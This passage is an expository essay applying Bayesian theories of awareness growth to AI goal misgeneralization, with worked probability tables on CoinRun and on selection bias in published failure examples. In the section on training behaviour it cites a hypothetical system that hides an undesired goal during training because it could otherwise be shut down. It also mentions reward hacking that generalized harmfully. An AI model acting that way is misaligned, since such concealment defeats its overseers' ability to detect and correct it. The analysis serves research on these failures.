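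Earman objected that if every new theory takes its prior from what is left in the catch-all, later theories start with smaller and smaller probabilities, and eventually a new theory may have almost no chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn replied that this happens only if the catch-all has a definite probability to use up.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all makes sense from the point of view of the person using it. To define it as everything outside the named hypotheses, the person would need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those nobody can yet describe. Steele and Stefánsson also deny that rationality requires everyone to have a catch-all. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, De Canson defends the catch-all and argues that all awareness growth is refinement. On this view, even the misty day comes from dividing an earlier possibility, that the weather would be something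 else.

The hypothesis that an AI failure has "some other explanation" is easy to understand, but its likelihood is harder to estimate because nobody can calculate how probable a behaviour would be under explanations that nobody has thought of. Wenmackers and Romeijn also leave this likelihood unspecified.

### The reverse Bayesian rule

Economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a single rule for both kinds of awareness growth. Let P be a person's probabilities before the list changes and P⁺ the probabilities afterwards. For any two possibilities A and B that the person had already considered and given some probability,

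P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

For example, if a cold, rainy day had a probability of 0.4 and a cold, snowy day 0.1, the first must remain four times as probable as the second when a new possibility is added. If misty weather is added with a probability of 0.2, the other two shrink to 0.32 and 0.08. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) is so named because this reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, in which evidence eliminates some possibilities and the rest grow in proportion.

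Karni and Vierø derived the rule from assumptions about how people choose. The most important one for new outcomes is that if two options differ only in situations a person already knew about, discovering further situations where both have the same result should not change which option the person prefers. The rule does not determine how much probability a new possibility should get. They compare this to ordinary Bayesianism, which doesn't determine anyone's priors either. Their later model (2016) also covers people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine.

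In Mahtani's counterexample, Bob shares a flat with his landlord. A visitor hears singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Because Bob is the only tenant the visitor has in mind, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both have a probability of 0.5. The visitor then realizes that there may be another tenant. Under the reverse Bayesian rule, the two statements must remain equally probable. The visitor must therefore give "another tenant is singing" a probability of zero, despite now being aware of that possibility.

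It would be more natural to keep the landlord and Bob equal and take the other tenant's probability from both, for instance with 0.4 for each and 0.2 for the other tenant. The probability that a tenant is singing then rises to 0.6. The rule still fails if it is restricted to pairs such as the landlord and Bob, as Mahtani's second example shows. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you think the tails side of coins of this kind always shows a lion. You then learn that some of them show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should both stay at 0.5, so the probability of Stonehenge has to come entirely from the lion's.

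The two examples have the same structure, yet the new possibility takes its probability from different places. The AI case has this structure too.

| | Version already considered | Broader description | New version | Source of the new version's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Bob is singing | A tenant is singing | Another tenant is singing | Bob and the landlord |
| Coin | The coin shows the lion | The coin shows tails | The coin shows Stonehenge | The lion only |
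| AI system | The reward is wrong | The task is misspecified | The agent learned a proxy | Disputed |

If people consider a wrong reward to be the only kind of misspecification, "the reward is wrong" and "the task is misspecified" have the same probability. Once they consider that a model might learn a proxy goal even when the reward is correct, the two probabilities can differ, and no rule based only on the old probabilities can determine by how much.

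Mahtani concludes that people often have some attitude to a possibility before they consciously consider it. A visitor to a large shared house would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of both residents of a small flat would be astonished to meet a third. Their earlier attitudes explain the difference and should guide the probabilities they now assign. By this standard, AI researchers also started with different attitudes. Christiano had separated malign failures from benign ones in 2018, so a learned proxy would have surprised him less than it would have surprised someone who knew only the list of specification gaming examples.

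Steele and Stefánsson object more broadly that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In their example, a cinema-goer realizes that films differ in how difficult their language is. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the film probably uses easy language, which the cinema-goer associates with thrillers. A thriller therefore becomes more probable relative to a comedy, even though the change was a refinement. Similarly, a researcher who realizes that agents can learn proxies may become less confident that a well-behaved agent has learned the intended goal.

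Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement for the rule. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) proposes handling awareness growth in two stages, first working out how the new set of possibilities relates to the old one, then assigning probabilities. Pettigrew examined whether the usual arguments for Bayesian learning could settle the question, and found that arguments supporting the same response to new evidence can support different responses to new possibilities. Roussos's order suits the AI case because a researcher has to decide what "misspecified" covers before deciding where the probability of a learned proxy should come from.

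### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no one has measured them. Suppose a researcher has trained an agent to play CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. Before testing it, the researcher considers three hypotheses:

- The agent has learned the intended goal (probability 0.6).
- The designers misspecified the task, so that the agent has learned something else (0.3).
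- Neither of these is correct, which is the catch-all (0.1).

The researcher then checks that the reward is correct, moves the coin, and sees the agent run past it while skilfully avoiding every obstacle.

Suppose the researcher uses "misspecified" in the broad sense and splits the 0.3 into 0.2 for a wrong reward and 0.1 for a learned proxy. If the agent has learned the intended goal, the evidence is improbable, although the agent could have failed to notice the coin, so the likelihood is 0.02. If the reward is wrong, the likelihood is also 0.02, because the check must have missed the flaw. If the agent has learned a proxy, the evidence is expected, so the likelihood is 0.9. The catch-all gets a likelihood of 0.1, which is little more than a guess.

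| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| Wrong reward | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Learned proxy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.78 |
| Catch-all | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.116 | 1 |

The learned proxy rises from 0.1 to about 0.78. Together, the two halves of the old hypothesis rise from 0.3 to about 0.81.

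A researcher who never divided the hypothesis can get the same total. The likelihood of a hypothesis with several versions is the average of their likelihoods, weighted by how probable each version is if the hypothesis is true. For the misspecified task M, this is

P(E | M) = (0.2/0.3) × 0.02 + (0.1/0.3) × 0.9 ≈ 0.313

Multiplying by the prior of 0.3 gives 0.094, and dividing that by 0.116 gives 0.81 again. So splitting a hypothesis can't create support for it, provided the researcher had already been averaging correctly.

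Few people would average correctly over the versions of a hypothesis if one of them had no name. A researcher who thinks of a misspecified task only as one with a wrong reward will use a likelihood of 0.02 for the whole hypothesis. The products are then 0.012, 0.006 and 0.010, and the probability of a misspecified task falls to about 0.21. The researcher would conclude that probably either the agent had learned the intended goal after all (0.43) or something unknown was going on (0.36). The new name corrects this mistake by drawing attention to the version of the hypothesis that predicts the evidence.

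If "misspecified" has its narrow sense, the learned proxy's prior probability has to come from the catch-all. Suppose the learned proxy gets 0.06 and the catch-all keeps 0.04, while the misspecified task keeps its prior of 0.3 and has a likelihood of 0.02. The products of prior and likelihood for the four hypotheses are then 0.012, 0.006, 0.054 and 0.004, which gives the learned proxy a posterior probability of about 0.71.

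| Method | Intended goal | Misspecified task | Learned proxy | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the misspecified task | 0.10 | 0.81, including the learned proxy | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Leave it whole and average correctly | 0.10 | 0.81 | – | 0.09 |
| Leave it whole and consider only wrong rewards | 0.43 | 0.21 | – | 0.36 |
| Take the learned proxy from the catch-all | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

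The probability that the agent learned a proxy ends up similar under refinement (0.78) and expansion (0.71). But the probability of misspecification rises from 0.3 to 0.81 under refinement and falls from 0.3 to 0.08 under expansion. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything that happened in the experiment and still disagree about whether it supports misspecification, the older explanation.

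The expansion is also inconsistent with the likelihood of 0.1 that the researcher first gave the whole catch-all. If 0.06 of the catch-all's 0.1 prior probability goes to a new hypothesis with a likelihood of 0.9, and the rest keeps a likelihood of 0.1, the average likelihood is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The researcher's first guess was far too low because they had not thought of the new hypothesis. This is a good reason to follow Wenmackers and Romeijn in leaving the catch-all's likelihood blank.

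The result also depends on how the researcher first divided the original probability of 0.3. If the learned proxy had been given only 0.01 of it, it would have ended at a probability of about 0.24. The check on the reward matters as much as the agent's behaviour. Without the check, running past the coin might have a likelihood of 0.5 under a wrong reward, since a faulty reward can easily favour doing so. The wrong reward would then end at about 0.47 and the learned proxy at 0.42.

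### Good behaviour in training

Until someone moves the coin, the only evidence is that the agent reliably collects it in the training levels. An agent with the intended goal would do this, and so would one that had learned to go to the end of the level. For any two hypotheses, the ratio of their posteriors is the ratio of their priors multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. The likelihoods here are equal, so the intended goal remains six times as probable as the learned proxy, however many training levels the agent completes.

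Good behaviour in training counts against a wrong reward, which often produces visibly strange behaviour such as the boat's circling. Suppose good behaviour has a likelihood of 0.95 under both the intended goal and the learned proxy, 0.3 under a wrong reward and 0.5 under the catch-all. The probability of the intended goal then rises from 0.6 to 0.74 and that of the learned proxy from 0.10 to 0.12, while that of a wrong reward falls from 0.2 to 0.08. A researcher who sees an agent behave perfectly in training should therefore become slightly more confident that it has learned a proxy.

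Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case with two hypothetical systems, both very intelligent. One does its task as the designers intended. The other has an undesired goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. They behave identically in training, so the training score is no evidence that a system is the first kind rather than the second.

Something other than the training score has to justify the ratio of six to one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of goal misgeneralization doesn't predict which of the two goals a system will learn, only that it could learn either. They hope a better understanding of inductive biases will make goal misgeneralization predictable.

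An experiment can distinguish the two hypotheses only in situations where the goals call for different actions. In Shah and colleagues' version of the game with apples, shields and monsters, agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes sometimes met a world without monsters during training, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

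The agents from the short episodes did not completely ignore apples. Their behaviour was somewhere between preferring shields whenever possible and preferring them only when there were monsters. The worked example cannot represent such an agent because it allows only the intended goal and the proxy. A better calculation would spread the prior over the range of possible preferences, and the evidence would favour one part of that range.

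### Counting a case once

After the refinement, the misspecified task has a probability of 0.81 and the learned proxy 0.78. The first figure includes the second. If the two were competing explanations, their probabilities couldn't add up to more than 1. Someone who lists CoinRun under both misspecification and goal misgeneralization, then treats the two lists as separate evidence, counts it twice.

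The mistake is worse if someone then switches from the broad sense of misspecification to the narrow one. The CoinRun experiment raises the probability that something was wrong with the task as a whole but lowers the probability of a wrong reward from 0.2 to 0.03, so it would be an error to cite it as further evidence that designers write bad reward functions.

Bayes' theorem also requires that no two hypotheses on the list can be true together. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus had faulty rewards and generalized harmfully from them, so it doesn't fit a list with only "wrong reward" and "bad generalization" as separate entries. The list needs three entries: a wrong reward alone, bad generalization alone, and both. Evidence for the combination then counts once, although it raises the total probability of each fault.

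Shah and colleagues averaged their CoinRun results over ten random seeds, so the original finding is unlikely to be due to chance. But all ten agents trained in the same game with the coin in the same place. Their results are strong evidence about CoinRun and much weaker evidence about trained agents in general.

### Old evidence and prediction

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out a problem with applying Bayes' theorem to facts that are already known. If a person is certain of E, then P(E) = 1 and P(E | H) = 1, so the theorem gives P(H | E) = P(H). Evidence that everyone knew before a theory appeared could therefore never support it. Yet scientists regularly count such evidence, as they did when Einstein's general theory of relativity gained support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

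Wenmackers and Romeijn answer with the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. The inspector expects 1 percent of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and 20 percent if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125, for a careless one. If the two were equally probable at first, a careless kitchen is now over three million times as probable as a careful one.

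Both likelihoods are so low that the inspector thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips were contaminated. Contamination would make five positive results certain. The inspector assigns this hypothesis a prior as though the results weren't yet known, then applies the old results to all three hypotheses without testing another dish. If the priors are equal, contaminated strips are 1/0.00032, or 3,125, times as probable as a careless kitchen.

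This method is risky because anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits the known facts perfectly. The inspector could also have supposed that somebody poisoned exactly these five dishes, which would make the results certain too. Only a low prior can keep such a hypothesis from becoming the most probable one, and someone who sets that prior after seeing the results may set it too high.

Sterkenburg and de Heide examined how the method performs over time. A person who uses it might never settle on the truth if they keep adding false hypotheses, each invented to fit the data so far. One of their remedies gives a new hypothesis no credit for old data, by setting its likelihood for those data equal to the probability the person had previously given them.

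In the worked example, the researcher had given the evidence a probability of 0.028 before thinking of the learned proxy. If the idea came only after the agent had run past the coin, this stricter rule would replace the likelihood of 0.9 with 0.028. The learned proxy would then stay close to its starting probability of 0.06, instead of rising to 0.71, until a further test provided new evidence. Giving no credit seems too severe when the hypothesis is simple and plausible on other grounds, as contaminated test strips are. But the gap between 0.06 and 0.71 shows how much can depend on when someone thought of the explanation.

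The image classifiers are old evidence, because researchers had reported all three cases years before Shah and colleagues interpreted them as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also included a controversial system meant to recognize criminals from photographs of faces, and they described its misgeneralized goal as detecting smiles. That interpretation comes from critics who suggested that the non-criminals in the data were smiling. Such cases make the new category more useful, since it covers failures in several fields, but none of them could have shown it to be wrong.

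The CoinRun experiment, by contrast, tested a prediction. The agent could have turned back for the coin or stopped playing competently, and neither result would have shown the predicted failure. But Hubinger and colleagues had said only that an agent might pursue the proxy, so the experiment confirmed that such failures can happen, not that they usually do.

An explanation fitted to an old case can also lead to a new prediction. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that there was another planet. They chose its position to fit the irregularities, so the irregularities alone were weak evidence for it. But the explanation also predicted where the planet would appear in the sky, and astronomers found Neptune close to that position. An explanation of an old AI failure can gain the same kind of support if someone uses the proposed goal to correctly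 predict what the system will do after a change that nobody has tried.

### Examples chosen because they fail

The worked example concerns what one agent has learned, which is a separate question from how often trained systems learn proxies. Published examples are poor evidence about that frequency. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so these provide little information about how likely it is in practice.

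A simple model shows why. Suppose that a share f of possible training set-ups produces goal misgeneralization, and that researchers try n set-ups until they find a striking failure. The probability that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 50 attempts, the chance of finding at least one failure is about 0.92 if 5 percent of set-ups fail and almost exactly 1 if half do. Publishing an example therefore favours the higher rate by a factor of only 1.08. If the researchers also reported how many of the 50 set-ups failed, the two rates would be easy to tell apart, since about 2 or 3 failures would be expected at the lower rate and about 25 at the higher. Researchers who know which set-ups are likely to fail need fewer attempts to find an example, which makes a single example even less informative.

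Shah and colleagues describe two of their cases as found "in the wild", meaning that nobody built the system to fail in this way. One is the agent that followed a misleading partner, and the other, less certain case is InstructGPT's shoplifting advice. Such cases are somewhat better evidence of how often these failures occur. But they reached the paper because somebody noticed a surprising failure, and nobody counted the systems that generalized as intended.

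To get a real estimate of how often goal misgeneralization occurs, Shah and colleagues suggest taking features that stay fixed throughout training, varying them afterwards, and recording what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization. Their example is an imaginary assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to book restaurants, and it keeps doing so during the pandemic, when she would prefer a video call. The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of its training, as were the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries. They also suggest studying how goal misgeneralization changes as systems get larger.

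If a researcher varied 50 such features and 5 of them caused goal misgeneralization, the estimate would be 10 percent, with a margin of error from about 3 to 22 percent. An estimate like this could replace the invented prior of 0.1 in the worked example. But the calculation assumes that the researcher picked the 50 features at random from all those fixed in training, and no one has a complete list of them.
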